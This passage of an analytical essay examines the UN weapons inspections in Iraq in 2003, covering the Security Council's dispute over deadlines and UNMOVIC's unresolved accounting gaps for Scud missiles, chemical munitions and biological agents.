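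South Africa, which was not a member of the Council, suggested in a letter that the United Nations (2003) circulated that members should see the inspectors' key tasks while debating how to measure Iraq's cooperation "in a transparent and objective manner". It did not propose tests of its own. This was sensible advice, because governments might favour tests that Iraq would fail or easily pass, depending on whether they had decided on war or opposed it, and the inspectors had less at stake. However, the inspectors could not settle the main point in dispute, which was how much progress was enough.

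### Months, not weeks

Blix estimated on 7 March that resolving the key tasks would take "months", rather than weeks or years, even if outside pressure kept Iraq cooperative. Inspectors needed the time to verify sites and items, analyse documents, interview people and reach conclusions. The IAEA soon afterwards estimated that the nuclear questions would take two to three months. If Blix was right, Iraq could not have completed a verified disarmament by any of the March deadlines, however hard it tried, so those deadlines could test only its willingness.

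In early March Blix's plans ran well into the summer, but the Jamaica Observer's *Blix says Iraq is providing ‘great deal more of co-operation now’* (2003) reported him repeating that he would not ask the Council for more time. UNMOVIC was also not quite ready to start the 120-day period. Blix said at a news conference broadcast by CNN (2003) that it was "fairly close to being fully operational".

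According to Greenstock's account in the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council on 17 March that Britain had set out a smaller group of tasks, and that UNMOVIC would accept whatever time limit members set and then report for them to judge. Two days later Blix explained that his programme did not set separate deadlines for separate issues, such as anthrax and VX in March and drones in April, but that the Council could single out a few issues. He said the twelve tasks served the same purpose under resolution 1284, since progress on them could affect the Council's view of Iraq's cooperation.

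Unlike a mistaken suspension of sanctions, which the Council could have corrected fairly easily, an invasion was irreversible. Deadlines of days or weeks would therefore have required the Council to make the graver decision on less evidence. The United States and Britain answered that Iraq had already had twelve years and was cooperating only because of an army that could not wait on its borders indefinitely. Blix agreed that pressure had helped, which made it harder for those who wanted several more months of inspections to explain how they would maintain that pressure.

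### Why the Council adopted none of them

Nearly every proposal left the final judgement to the Council, but they differed on what would happen if the Council could not agree. Under the draft of 7 March, Iraq would fail unless the Council found that it had cooperated, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed that finding. Under the French, German and Russian plan, inspections would continue unless the Council voted for something else, and France or Russia could have vetoed a resolution authorising force. Since everybody expected the permanent members to disagree, each side had reason to resist the other's wording even if they could have agreed on a date.

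The sponsors needed nine votes and no veto. President Jacques Chirac had said on 10 March that France would vote against an ultimatum leading to war. A week later the sponsors withdrew their draft without a vote and blamed France for their failure to find nine supporters, according to a Reuters report in NZ Herald's *Blix lists 12 disarmament tasks left for Iraq*. France had only one of the fifteen votes, so its opposition cannot fully explain why the sponsors fell short of nine. But the prospect of a French veto gave undecided members less reason to support an unpopular resolution that would probably fail anyway.

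Greenstock told the Council that day that any chance for diplomacy had depended on "our being convinced" that Iraq would cooperate. By that standard, the sponsors would decide whether Iraq had done enough, whatever role the resolution gave the Council. That evening, President Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq.

The Council still met on 19 March to hear Blix present the work programme. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 8 to 20 March 2003* records that he said it now seemed to have "only limited practical relevance". The Council took no decision on it, and John Negroponte, the US ambassador, refused to consider it. Blix had written that the programme assumed immediate, unconditional and active cooperation by Iraq. According to the Inquiry, Negroponte replied that such cooperation had been "manifestly lacking", and that without it and without sound information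 about the years since 1998, nobody could draw up a realistic programme or even outline the key issues.

He was right that a list based largely on records from before 1998 might miss a newer programme, and UNMOVIC had admitted that it knew little about the later years. But the tasks were supposed to show whether Iraq was cooperating, and the Council could not have used them for that if it approved them only once Iraq was cooperating fully.

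## Missile gaps: warheads, propellant and seven engines

UNMOVIC's list of clusters began with the Scud missiles, which had once been closer to settled than any of Iraq's other weapons. In 1997, UNSCOM's commissioners accepted that 817 of the 819 imported missiles were effectively accounted for. Most of the missile questions on the January 1999 list were about what Iraq would have needed to fire a hidden missile and whether it had built missiles of its own.

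### Conventional warheads

Iraq declared 940 warheads for its Scud-type missiles. It had imported 819 with the missiles and had made, or was making, another 121. It said it had fired or used up 680 of them. That left 260 to destroy after the ceasefire, 50 under supervision and 210 in secret.

Amorim's panel gave the results of the search for remnants in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999* (1999). UNSCOM had accounted for 83 of 107 imported conventional warheads and some 80 of 103 Iraqi-made ones:

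(107 − 83) + (103 − 80) = 24 + 23 = 47

UNSCOM rounded each part to 25 and reported some 50 warheads missing. Even the categories were uncertain, because the panel described all 103 Iraqi-made warheads as conventional, while UNSCOM's own table lists 25 of them as special (chemical or biological).

Inspectors began digging for warhead remnants in August 1997. Until they finished, a shortfall might only have meant that some remnants were still buried. By June 1998 they had surveyed and excavated every site Iraq had declared, and UNSCOM strongly presumed that it had collected all the remnants. Iraq might still have destroyed the missing warheads at an undeclared site, removed the pieces, counted some warheads twice, or kept the warheads. UNSCOM worried less about the explosive in a hidden warhead than that the warhead would suggest a hidden missile, since Iraq had little reason to keep a warhead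 without one.

Some of the confusion was probably clerical. Experts who met Iraqi officials in Baghdad in February 1998 wanted to resolve questions about duplicate counting and warhead markings. In mid-1998 UNSCOM thought about 30 of the 50 missing warheads were Iraqi-made, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, but by the following January its estimate was about 25. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, later found that the distinction between imported and Iraqi-made warheads had become unclear while Iraq was destroying them, and that nobody had ever reconciled the two. Mislabelling can't explain the total shortfall, because it only moves warheads between the two categories, and both were short. Double counting could explain it, but inspectors needed Iraq's production and acquisition records to check, and Iraq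 did not supply them.

### Special warheads and the missing rings

The count of special warheads came much closer to balancing. Iraq declared 75. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 29 and taken one away for analysis. It also identified remnants of 43 to 45 of the 45 that Iraq had destroyed in secret. This accounted for 73 to 75 warheads, but UNMOVIC kept the question open, largely because it doubted Iraq's declared total.

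In August 1995, just after Kamal's defection, the head of Iraq's main missile facility described one order for 75 containers to hold the agents and a later one for 25. A few weeks later Al-Saadi gave the total as 75 warheads, 50 chemical and 25 biological. In 1997 he said that UNSCOM had been wrongly told of 75 chemical warheads plus 25 biological. If the true total was 100, 25 to 27 warheads were missing instead of two at most. The innocent explanation is that somebody counted the 25 biological warheads twice. That is easy to believe, but UNMOVIC wanted production documents to confirm it.

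UNSCOM also tested the total by counting the structural rings that Iraq bought abroad for the warheads it made. Inspectors expected to find 196 to 200 rings and could account for 170 to 180, which left between 16 (196 − 180) and 30 (200 − 170) missing.

This check became harder while the inspectors were away. Iraq explained in 2003 that some of the rings it had imported were ready to use and others needed final machining, and that the unfinished ones could also go into the body of a missile. It had owned several thousand unfinished rings in 1998 and had since used about half of them in its Al Samoud 2 missiles. UNMOVIC concluded that nobody could now count the unfinished rings accurately. It was willing to count only the finished ones if Iraq's production records showed that all its warheads had used finished rings. Iraq said that it could not easily have machined the unfinished rings, but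 Al-Saadi had told UNMOVIC in July 2002 that such rings were easy to make.

The missing rings raised a further worry about the conventional warheads. UNSCOM had found no Iraqi-made warheads filled with explosive, but it had found some filled with chemical or biological agent. UNMOVIC thought this suggested that Iraq had intended all its Iraqi-made warheads for such agents. If so, the 23 missing warheads were far more dangerous than conventional ones. The inference was weak because Iraq said it had fired a few Iraqi-made warheads in the Gulf War, and the Iraq Survey Group presumed that these were concrete.

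Inspectors also could not fully trust the recovered remnants. Iraq admitted adding nose cones to one destruction site so that UNSCOM would believe it had found every warhead. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq also moved and removed pieces at some sites.

Iraq's account of when it had destroyed the warheads was also doubtful. Iraq said 15 biological warheads had reached a site at Nibai at 10 p.m. on 8 July 1991 and it had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM's experts found physical evidence that Iraq had not destroyed all 15 at once. Until Iraq admitted its biological programme in 1995, inspectors had found remnants only of chemical warheads, which suggested to UNMOVIC that Iraq might have kept the biological ones until then. UNSCOM tried to check the timing by comparing the declared movements with aerial or satellite images of the hiding places,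 but Iraq kept naming the wrong hiding places.

These doubts are more about when the warheads were destroyed than whether they were. A warhead in fragments cannot be used, whether Iraq blew it up in 1991 or in 1995. But if Iraq had kept warheads after July 1991, it had probably also kept missiles to carry them, and its whole account of that summer would be less credible. UNMOVIC could almost have closed the question on the count alone, but it stayed open because Iraq had changed its story so often.

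### Propellant

A Scud burns a fuel with an oxidiser, a second liquid that supplies the oxygen. Iraq's declarations for the two liquids also balanced on paper.

| | Main fuel (tonnes) | Oxidiser (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 818 | 2,895 |
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 20 | 52 |
| Destroyed in secret, August–September 1991 | 137 | 407 |

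UNSCOM had no documents to support the 544 tonnes in the last row or the imports, and it had calculated the amount used from each missile's technical requirements. Iraq had bought about 3.5 tonnes of oxidiser per missile, so 407 tonnes of oxidiser would have been enough for roughly 115 missiles. There was also uncertainty about some 150 tonnes of leftover oxidiser that Iraq said it had collected in 1990 and tried to restore. Iraq claimed that most of this had failed its tests and was later destroyed, again without evidence.

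Liquid propellant leaves no numbered parts to dig up, so UNSCOM concentrated on documents. It knew of two inventory diaries covering the period of the destruction and asked for them. UNSCOM's paper *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* described the solution, a documentary record of the destruction, as "simple and quick". Iraq said it did not have the diaries, and repeated this when UNMOVIC asked again in January 2003.

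In June 1998 Iraq said that its missile propellant would no longer be usable, because the fuel could be stored for seven years and the oxidiser for ten. If that was true, the missing records no longer mattered, because even a hidden stock could not have fuelled a missile. UNMOVIC accepted similar reasoning about wheat cover smut, but it investigated the propellant and concluded that any remaining stock would still be usable. Iraq therefore still had to show that it had destroyed the propellant.

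Inspectors could at least test Iraq's argument without Iraq's records, and it might have closed the gap if the chemistry had supported it. The argument failed, so UNMOVIC had to ask for the same two diaries that UNSCOM had wanted.

### The seven engines

In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had secretly destroyed, which listed 85 imported missiles and seven made in Iraq. The seven seemed to contradict Iraq's claim that it had not produced a single operational missile by January 1991. Iraq said they were training items, and in 1997 it specified that they were engines, made in April 1990 and delivered to a missile unit. UNSCOM found no remnants of the seven at the sites where it identified 83 of the 85 imported engines.

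Seven home-made missiles would have mattered more than seven missing imported ones. The supplier had confirmed how many missiles it sold to Iraq, but only Iraq could say how many it had built. If it had built seven that worked, inspectors could not assume it had built no more.

There were reasons to suspect that Iraq had got further than it admitted. In early 1988 it had told its factories to plan for 1,000 missiles, and for years it said the engine project was mainly a way to learn to make agricultural pumps. In April 1990, the month it said it made the seven engines, it set up a new brigade to be equipped with missiles. UNSCOM asked for papers on the brigade's weapons but received 64 pages on subjects such as staff, radios and cars. However, experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 judged that Iraq could have assembled only a limited number of engines by the end of 1990 and still had production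 problems. UNMOVIC added that in 1998 Iraq was having trouble with a smaller engine based on the same technology.

### How melting prevented a count

UNSCOM tried to estimate the maximum possible number of engines by counting their main parts. Each engine needed a combustion chamber and nozzle, which Iraq made itself. It also needed a turbo-pump, which Iraq had to import, to feed in the propellant.

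Iraq said it had made about 80 chamber assemblies, of which it had rejected 54 to 57, used 16 in tests and accepted 7 to 10 that it never used. It conceded that the number of rejects was an estimate based on expected production, so it could not confirm its own total. The total for turbo-pumps was firmer because the supplier told UNSCOM how many it had delivered. Iraq had received 35 of the 305 it ordered. It said it had used 14 in tests and destroyed 20, and that the manufacturer had used up the last one and kept it, although documents showed that all 35 reached Iraq. UNSCOM also had proof that some pumps arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have tested them.

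If Iraq had no other source of pumps, these figures limit how many engines it could have built itself. By its own account, it had at most 21 pumps left after its tests, too few for a large missile force but enough for the seven engines. UNSCOM had also not verified every foreign supply of engine parts.

The inspectors then dug for remains of the parts at a desert site where Iraq said it had blown up and buried many of them. They found far fewer than Iraq had listed. Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing items in 1992 and melted them in foundries. Inspectors examined the resulting blocks and again found too little metal to account for the parts. Iraq then said it had thrown the missing items into rivers. In July 1998 inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq said it had dumped.

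Inspectors can identify a blown-up missile engine from its pieces, as they did with the 83 imported engines, but a melted turbo-pump is a lump of metal that could equally have been a pipe. UNSCOM therefore gave up counting parts and tried to match the total weight, which it estimated at 108 tonnes. The weights did not match. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes but presented 91 blocks weighing 89 tonnes, because the foundries had been melting other things at the same time. Only 24 blocks showed signs of engine parts, and they contained evidence of only three turbo-pumps. Even a matching weight would not have settled the matter, since the scrap might still have left out the few parts that mattered.

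UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, written after the war, acknowledged that Iraq's secret destruction had made full accountability essentially impossible. The inspectors could have reached that conclusion about the engine parts in 1998. Iraq was to blame for the missing evidence, but asking it for a complete count of melted parts was no longer a useful test of whether it had kept any.

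### Reopening the figure of 817

In 1999 Amorim's panel repeated UNSCOM's figure of 817 missiles but left out the qualification "effectively". Four years later UNMOVIC questioned 14 of them, which Iraq said it had used as targets in a project to develop a missile interceptor. Some Iraqi documents supported the claim. But UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used up valuable weapons in this way, and the available data confirmed very few launches from that time. If Iraq had launched none of the 14, the number of unexplained missiles would rise from two to 16.

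UNMOVIC was not satisfied with the kind of evidence that UNSCOM's commissioners had accepted, but it cited no new discovery about the targets. Its doubts were reasonable but not compelling, since UNSCOM had accepted Iraq's declaration that it had used 69 missiles in various tests and experiments.

UNMOVIC thought that the missing warheads and propellant, along with the 14 missiles, might belong to a hidden missile force. Such a force would also have needed launchers, but the account of those was strong. The supplier had confirmed how many it sold, and UNSCOM had accounted for every mobile launcher that Iraq declared. UNMOVIC could point only to unresolved details, including a 50-tonne trailer that Iraq said was stolen and a middleman's offer of five dismantled launchers, which Iraq said it had refused. The gaps also shared a cause, the secret destruction of 1991, so finding several together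 was weaker evidence of a hidden force than it appeared.

The figure of 817 was never formally final. UNSCOM's commissioners had said they were satisfied, but no rule bound their successors to that judgement or defined the grounds for reopening it. Inspectors did need some freedom to reopen figures, as UNSCOM's reversals after Kamal's defection had shown. Reopening a figure because new inspectors judge old evidence more strictly is harder to defend, because it gives the inspected country less reason to try to settle anything.

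After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group recovered an internal Iraqi account that traced the imported missiles by serial number and explained the fate of 816 of them, one fewer than UNSCOM's figure. Iraq had apparently based its declaration of the secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others, a method prone to error. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had no Scuds after 1991, though one former minister believed that it kept two to four. He inferred this because Saddam Hussein's son Qusay became irritated when a colleague pestered him about the missile balance.

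### What Iraq offered in February and March 2003

Iraq made several new offers in the last weeks of inspections. They fitted some of UNMOVIC's requests better than others.

| Gap | What inspectors wanted | What Iraq offered |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional warheads | Production and quality-control records | A recount, joint excavations and the names of eight people who had moved and destroyed the warheads (3 March) |
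| Special warheads | Production plans, the minutes of a committee on keeping banned items, and an explanation of the late biological warheads | An account of how it had obtained and used the rings |
| Propellant | Two diaries | Nothing new; Iraq said it did not have them |
| Seven engines | Remnants to analyse | Metal fragments that it said came from Iraqi-made engines (February) |
| Chambers and turbo-pumps | Melted remnants to analyse | A paper on engine production, with 46 more names (3 March) |
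| 14 missiles used as targets | Videotapes and tracking data | More information about the project (8 February), which UNMOVIC found insufficient |

UNMOVIC also wanted the missile force commander's two reports from 1991. They might have done more to settle the missile account than any single item in the table, because they could have shown how many missiles Iraq had at the end of the war and just after the Council banned them.

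The recount was probably Iraq's most useful offer. Iraq proposed to dig at the sites where it had destroyed warheads itself and at those where UNSCOM had supervised the destruction, which might have exposed double counting or mislabelling. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the proposal in early March and could not tell whether it would help. Iraq had earlier withheld the engine fragments because UNSCOM wanted to send them to foreign laboratories. The fragments were less promising than the recount because analysis could have shown the metal's composition and origin, but probably not whether there had been seven engines.

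Inspectors could have asked the people Iraq named what they had built, moved or destroyed, and compared their answers. This would have taken time, and testimony would have had to substitute for records. For the propellant, UNMOVIC suggested no alternative to the diaries, so if Iraq really had lost them, it had no way to resolve the issue.

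## Chemical gaps: bombs, mustard shells and production equipment

The Scud account began with a total that the supplier had confirmed. Inspectors had no such total for chemical weapons because they never got the information they wanted from the companies that had sold Iraq empty shells, bombs and rockets. Iraq declared that it had held more than 200,000 "special munitions", made or bought for chemical or biological agents. It said it had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled munitions by the end of 1988. UNSCOM (1999) could not fully verify these figures. It based its accounting on the 127,941 munitions, filled and empty, that Iraq said it still had in January 1991.

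UNSCOM was highly confident about the roughly 56,000 munitions it listed as remaining after the Gulf War. It was less sure about those Iraq said the wartime bombing had destroyed, and even less sure about those Iraq had destroyed in secret. The total number of munitions was also in doubt.

### The Air Force document

In July 1998, Iraq took the Air Force document, a record of wartime bomb use, from an UNSCOM inspector who had found it in a safe at air force headquarters. Iraq gave it to UNMOVIC more than four years later. Blix described it to the Security Council on 27 January 2003, in a briefing reproduced by the website Al-Bab. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document indicated that its air force had dropped only 13,000. UNMOVIC put the exact difference at 6,526.

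Bombs dropped on Iran in the 1980s matter to a disarmament account because they determine how many Iraq had left:

left in 1991 = acquired − used before 1991

The bombs in UNSCOM's inventory for January 1991 total about 16,200. Adding the 19,500 that Iraq said it had used implies that Iraq had acquired about 35,700. If that total is right, the two figures for wartime use imply very different numbers of bombs left over.

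| | Using Iraq's declaration | Using the Air Force document |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 35,700 | 35,700 |
| Used, 1983–1988 | 19,500 | 13,000 |
| Left in January 1991 | 16,200 | 22,700 |

Iraq could have proved what happened to all 16,200 bombs and still have had 6,500 more. The material balance would not have shown the extra bombs, and UNSCOM learned of the problem only because an inspector opened the safe that held the evidence.

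Blix's figure of about 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent came from these bombs. That is about 150 kilograms a bomb, close to what UNMOVIC assumed for other mustard bombs. The total is more than the 690 tonnes of agent that Iraq had destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision.

Most of the 1,000 tonnes would have been mustard, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and can kill if inhaled. Before the document came to light, the mustard account had nearly balanced. In tonnes:

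2,850 made − 2,070 used − 100 discarded − 596 destroyed under supervision = 84

The shortfall was about 3 per cent of production. The document could have increased it roughly tenfold.

However, the estimate of 1,000 tonnes assumes that all the undropped bombs existed and were full. Iraq's records supported its declared mustard production and filling for 1987 and 1988, but inspectors had no complete records for the earlier years of the war. Iraq might have filled fewer bombs than it declared, or left some at bases and depots when the war ended. The United Nations (2004) later reported that nobody knew whether Iraq had collected all its unused chemical weapons after the war.

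### Three missing air bases

Iraq said the document was incomplete because the Iraqi officer who compiled the figures in 1995 had left out chemical munitions kept at three air bases. It said those bases had been occupied in 1991 and their records destroyed. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003.

The explanation covers the whole gap only if the three bases accounted for a third of all the chemical bombs Iraq said it had dropped. That is plausible if they were among the busiest. But if their records were missing, Iraq must have reached its figure of 19,500 another way, perhaps by subtracting the bombs it had left from the number it had acquired. In that case the figure was not independent evidence of use, because it would have made the account balance however many bombs Iraq had dropped on Iran.

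UNMOVIC asked for the name and whereabouts of the officer, who could have explained which bases he had covered and what sources he had used. It also asked for complete records of chemical munitions use from every military organisation. Both requests were sensible because a list drawn up in 1995 is weaker evidence than a wartime log, whichever side it favours.

Iraq gained little by handing over the document. Blix said he was encouraged that it had done so, but in the same briefing he used the document to estimate how many tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Inspectors could hardly have ignored the figures. Still, a government watching this might conclude that producing an incomplete record is riskier than saying no record exists.

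### The 550 mustard shells

Iraq also declared that it had lost 550 mustard-filled artillery shells shortly after the Gulf War. UNSCOM found no trace of them. Iraq argued that nobody needed to account for the shells because the agent inside would have degraded long ago.

UNSCOM could test this claim because inspectors had recovered a dozen similar shells from a former storage site in 1997 and 1998. Samples taken in April 1998 showed that the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. UNMOVIC later tested shells stored for more than twelve years and also found high-purity mustard, so the missing shells, if they existed, would probably still have worked.

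The same argument succeeded for sarin, a nerve agent. Iraqi documents showed that Iraq's sarin was on average less than 60 per cent pure and fell below the country's own minimum of 40 per cent within 3 to 12 months. About 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs, holding about 40 tonnes of sarin-type agents, were unaccounted for, but UNMOVIC thought this agent was probably no longer usable. It was more worried about the 550 mustard shells, although they held only a couple of tonnes of agent.

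UNMOVIC also cited the shell samples when it suggested that usable mustard bombs might remain in Iraq. This inference was weaker because the shells had kept their contents well, while Iraq's documents recorded many mustard bombs leaking as the agent degraded and pressure built up inside them.

Storage life was also central to the question of VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents. Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes and said the agent had decayed quickly, but it had almost no records for 1990, could not account for key ingredients and disputed the traces found on its warheads. VX stayed on every list of unresolved issues because inspectors could not rule out that Iraq had made VX pure and stable enough to store, or had put it into weapons.

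### How small is small enough?

Iraq said it had fired more than 54,000 chemical shells, mostly filled with mustard, between 1984 and 1988. A 1 per cent error in that figure would be 540 shells, almost exactly the number missing.

UNSCOM did accept some discrepancies. Iraq declared another 13,000 mustard shells it still had after the Gulf War, and UNSCOM accounted for 12,792, or 208 fewer. It attributed differences like this to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. That was reasonable, since the errors went both ways. UNSCOM counted 425 more empty rockets than Iraq had declared. UNSCOM also accepted that Iraq had converted 15,616 empty chemical shells to ordinary explosive ones, although its inspectors had found only 1,779.

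UNSCOM treated the 550 shells differently because they were full, probably usable and, by Iraq's own account, lost rather than miscounted. It also thought that settling the matter would make Iraq's other unverified losses easier to believe. Accepting that 550 filled shells had disappeared would have made it harder to object when Iraq said other items had disappeared too.

In March 2003 Iraq changed its explanation. Its Depot Inspection Commission reported that the discrepancy might have come from approximations in Iraq's declaration of December 2002, in which case the 550 shells might never have existed. This is plausible given the size of the numbers, but Iraq had been reporting the loss for years before that declaration, so the approximations must have been much older. It also doesn't explain why Iraq had said the shells were lost. UNMOVIC said it would review the new accounting and gave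 no revised figure. It considered the issue unresolved and a concern because the shells would probably be militarily useful. The issue stayed unresolved after the invasion, and the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Final Report* describes the information investigators obtained about the shells as inconsistent.

A larger gap in the mustard account attracted less attention. Iraq said that 438 mustard bombs had burned in an accidental fire in 1988. UNSCOM saw the remains of several hundred and counted all 438 as accounted for. UNMOVIC applied a stricter standard to the same evidence, as it did with the 14 Scuds that Iraq said it had used as targets, and listed up to 450 bombs as unaccounted for. These held about 70 tonnes of agent, more than thirty times as much as the shells.

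### Bad records or hidden weapons

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, later argued that such gaps were to be expected. He said in The Intercept's *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015) that Iraq had used 101,000 chemical munitions in the war with Iran, and he doubted that the United States could have kept track of many of its own weapons in such a war. Iraq's chemical shells also often looked identical to its conventional ones, and sometimes only an X-ray could tell them apart.

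UNMOVIC came across an example of poor record-keeping in January 2003, when its inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads at a depot south-west of Baghdad. Iraq then disclosed four more at another depot, where inspectors later found another two. Iraq said the 12 had been overlooked since 1991 and came from a batch of about 2,000 stored at the first depot during the Gulf War. The following month an Iraqi commission of inquiry said they came from a batch of fewer than 20, which the country's main chemical weapons plant had received in 1989 for training and for copying the design. One warhead contained contaminated water, consistent with a trial filling.

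Blix told the Council that the rockets might have been overlooked, or might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". He noted that the bunker was relatively new, so somebody must have moved the rockets there within the past few years. UNMOVIC's paper suggested the find could show that Iraq had no complete inventory of these warheads. That would make innocent losses more likely, but it would also make hidden weapons harder to detect, because nobody could say what a full inventory should contain. Duelfer's point is a good reason to expect some gap, but it does not indicate how large a gap inspectors should have accepted.

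### The glass equipment

The question about production equipment was much closer to being resolved. In 1997 Iraq told UNSCOM about 16 pieces of glass equipment for small-scale chemical production. When UNSCOM asked for an explanation, Iraq presented another 181. It had removed the equipment from its main chemical weapons site before inspectors first arrived in 1991, and had moved it around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Iraq destroyed all 197 pieces under UNSCOM's supervision in late 1997.

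These pieces were no longer missing. But they had come from only two of 20 containers, and UNSCOM wanted to be sure it had accounted for everything Iraq had taken from the site. Iraq explained the movements in July 1998. UNSCOM then needed only to check the explanation in the field, but Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August.

By March 2003 the question had changed. UNMOVIC still had a cluster on chemical process equipment and recalled the old priority issue, but it did not mention the containers in its list of actions for Iraq. It asked for two other things:

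- evidence of what had happened to a credit of 738,145 dinars, then worth about $2.2 million, that Iraq's chemical weapons organisation held with 15 foreign companies at the end of 1988;
- an inventory of the equipment buried at the main production site.

The credit might have paid for equipment that Iraq never declared. Investigating it was useful because it could reveal an error in the total, which checking the movements of known containers might not. But the evidence came from the papers found at Kamal's farm in 1995, so inspectors could have raised the issue much sooner. Iraq now faced two more questions about equipment when it had almost finished answering an earlier one.

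The request for an inventory had a firmer basis, because recent events suggested that equipment inspectors had treated as eliminated could return to use. UNSCOM had seen tens of pieces of equipment under the rubble of bombed buildings but could not count them exactly. While inspectors were away, Iraq dug up 29 pieces and stored them, saying it wanted to protect them from theft. It had also repaired three pieces that it had earlier destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision.

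UNMOVIC acknowledged that even a complete account of the production equipment would not rule out a weapons plant. Iraq's civilian factories had several hundred major pieces of similar corrosion-resistant equipment, and Iraq could in theory have assembled a plant from those. It would also have needed the right ingredients to use the plant.

### Evidence or a decision

UNMOVIC (2003) told the Council in February that most of the open issues needed supporting evidence from documents, participants' testimony or physical remains. The chances of finding such evidence differed considerably among the three gaps.

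| Gap | Type of problem | Evidence that might have helped | Position in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,526 bombs | An uncertain starting point | The officer's testimony; records from other military organisations | UNMOVIC was reviewing Iraq's explanation |
| 550 mustard shells | A small known loss | Depot records behind Iraq's new accounting | UNMOVIC had still to review the accounting |
| Equipment moved in containers | An unfinished check | Visits to the places Iraq had named; interviews | UNMOVIC had turned to other questions about equipment |

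Inspectors could have checked Iraq's specific account of the containers against the sites and the memories of the people who moved them. If the evidence had supported the account, inspectors could have closed UNSCOM's priority issue, even though questions about purchases and buried equipment remained.

Evidence might also have settled the question of the shells. If original depot records had shown that Iraq owned 550 fewer than it had declared, there would have been no missing shells to find. If Iraq had only a new set of estimates, the Council would have had to decide whether it could tolerate a couple of tonnes of usable mustard remaining unaccounted for. The missing shells were about 4 per cent of the mustard shells Iraq declared for 1991, far too few to give it a significant arsenal. But 550 working shells could still kill people, and the Council had little reason to be lenient because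 Iraq's explanations kept changing.

Settling the bomb account would almost certainly have required a decision about how large a gap to accept. Inspectors could not dig up bombs that had exploded in Iran, and Iraq said the records of the three bases no longer existed. The officer might have made the explanation more convincing, but he could hardly have accounted for more than 6,000 bombs from memory. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from a small number of old munitions, but the Council did not have that finding in March 2003.

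A simple percentage limit would not have helped much. A 5 per cent limit would have settled the question of the shells but not the bombs, even though the bombs were more likely to have leaked. The Council would have had to consider the condition of the weapons and how easily Iraq could replace them. UNMOVIC thought mustard would be the easiest chemical agent for Iraq to make on its own, since it had the sulphur, chlorine and ethylene. Inspectors would therefore have had to watch for new production even if Iraq had accounted for every old bomb, which is an argument for accepting some doubt about the old weapons. On the other hand, Iraq would have had to modify its factories significantly to produce mustard again, which inspectors might have noticed, whereas it could have used a surviving stock of intact shells without building anything.

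## Biological gaps: anthrax and the R-400 bombs

UNSCOM doubted some of Iraq's declared totals for chemical weapons, but it could compare them with the evidence. For biological weapons, it trusted neither side of the account, so the January 1999 report that Türk and van Walsum had circulated contained no biological balance and no missing quantity for Iraq to explain.

### Neither side of the balance

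One side of the balance is how much agent Iraq made, and Iraq said it no longer had production records. The papers from Kamal's farm ran to more than a million pages, but only about 200 documents concerned biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign journals. UNSCOM had little or no confidence in the quantities of agent Iraq declared, or in the amount of growth media it said it had acquired to make the agent.

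Inspectors also could not fully establish what became of the agent. They had good evidence that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin and had destroyed some of them, but they could not tell how many it had filled, or with what. For example, laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven warheads, although Iraq had declared only five with anthrax. In response, Iraq reversed its warhead figures in July 1998 and declared 16 anthrax warheads. The new figure was consistent with the laboratory result, but inspectors could hardly rely on a declaration that Iraq changed whenever they found contradictory evidence.

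Iraq also pressed the experts for a "quality assessment" of whether any weapons or agent remained. UNSCOM replied that it did not know whether the agent was liquid or dried, what Iraq had added to preserve it, or how Iraq had stored it. UNSCOM also said that resolution 687 required Iraq to give up biological weapons whatever their condition.

### Eleven smaller questions

UNMOVIC had no firm totals either, but it divided the file into seven clusters on agents and four on the work behind them.

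| Cluster | Main open question |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | How much Iraq made, and whether it destroyed the bulk stock |
| Botulinum toxin | How much Iraq made in 1989 and 1991 |
| Aflatoxin and related fungal poisons | Why Iraq chose such a weak agent, and how many weapons it filled |
| Wheat cover smut | Who approved and paid for the work |
| *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gas gangrene | Whether Iraq made more than the 340 litres it declared |
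| Ricin | When the work began and how much Iraq made |
| Undeclared agents | What Iraq did with a growth medium suited to bacteria it had not declared producing |
| Drying of agents | Whether Iraq dried anthrax in bulk after 1990 |
| Production of bacterial agents | Whether the fermenters stood idle as long as Iraq said |
| Genetic engineering and viruses | What Iraq did with camelpox, and whether it worked on smallpox |
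| Simulants, harmless stand-ins for agents | How much Iraq made, and when |

UNMOVIC made some of the judgements about quality that UNSCOM had refused to make. It concluded that botulinum toxin made and stored as Iraq described would have lost most or all of its potency, and that any remaining aflatoxin would have degraded too. The amount of botulinum toxin Iraq had made still mattered because Iraq used the same fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria multiply, to produce anthrax. If Iraq had made less toxin than it declared, it would have had more fermenter time for anthrax. Simulants mattered for the same reason. A single set of fermenter logbooks could have helped to settle several clusters.

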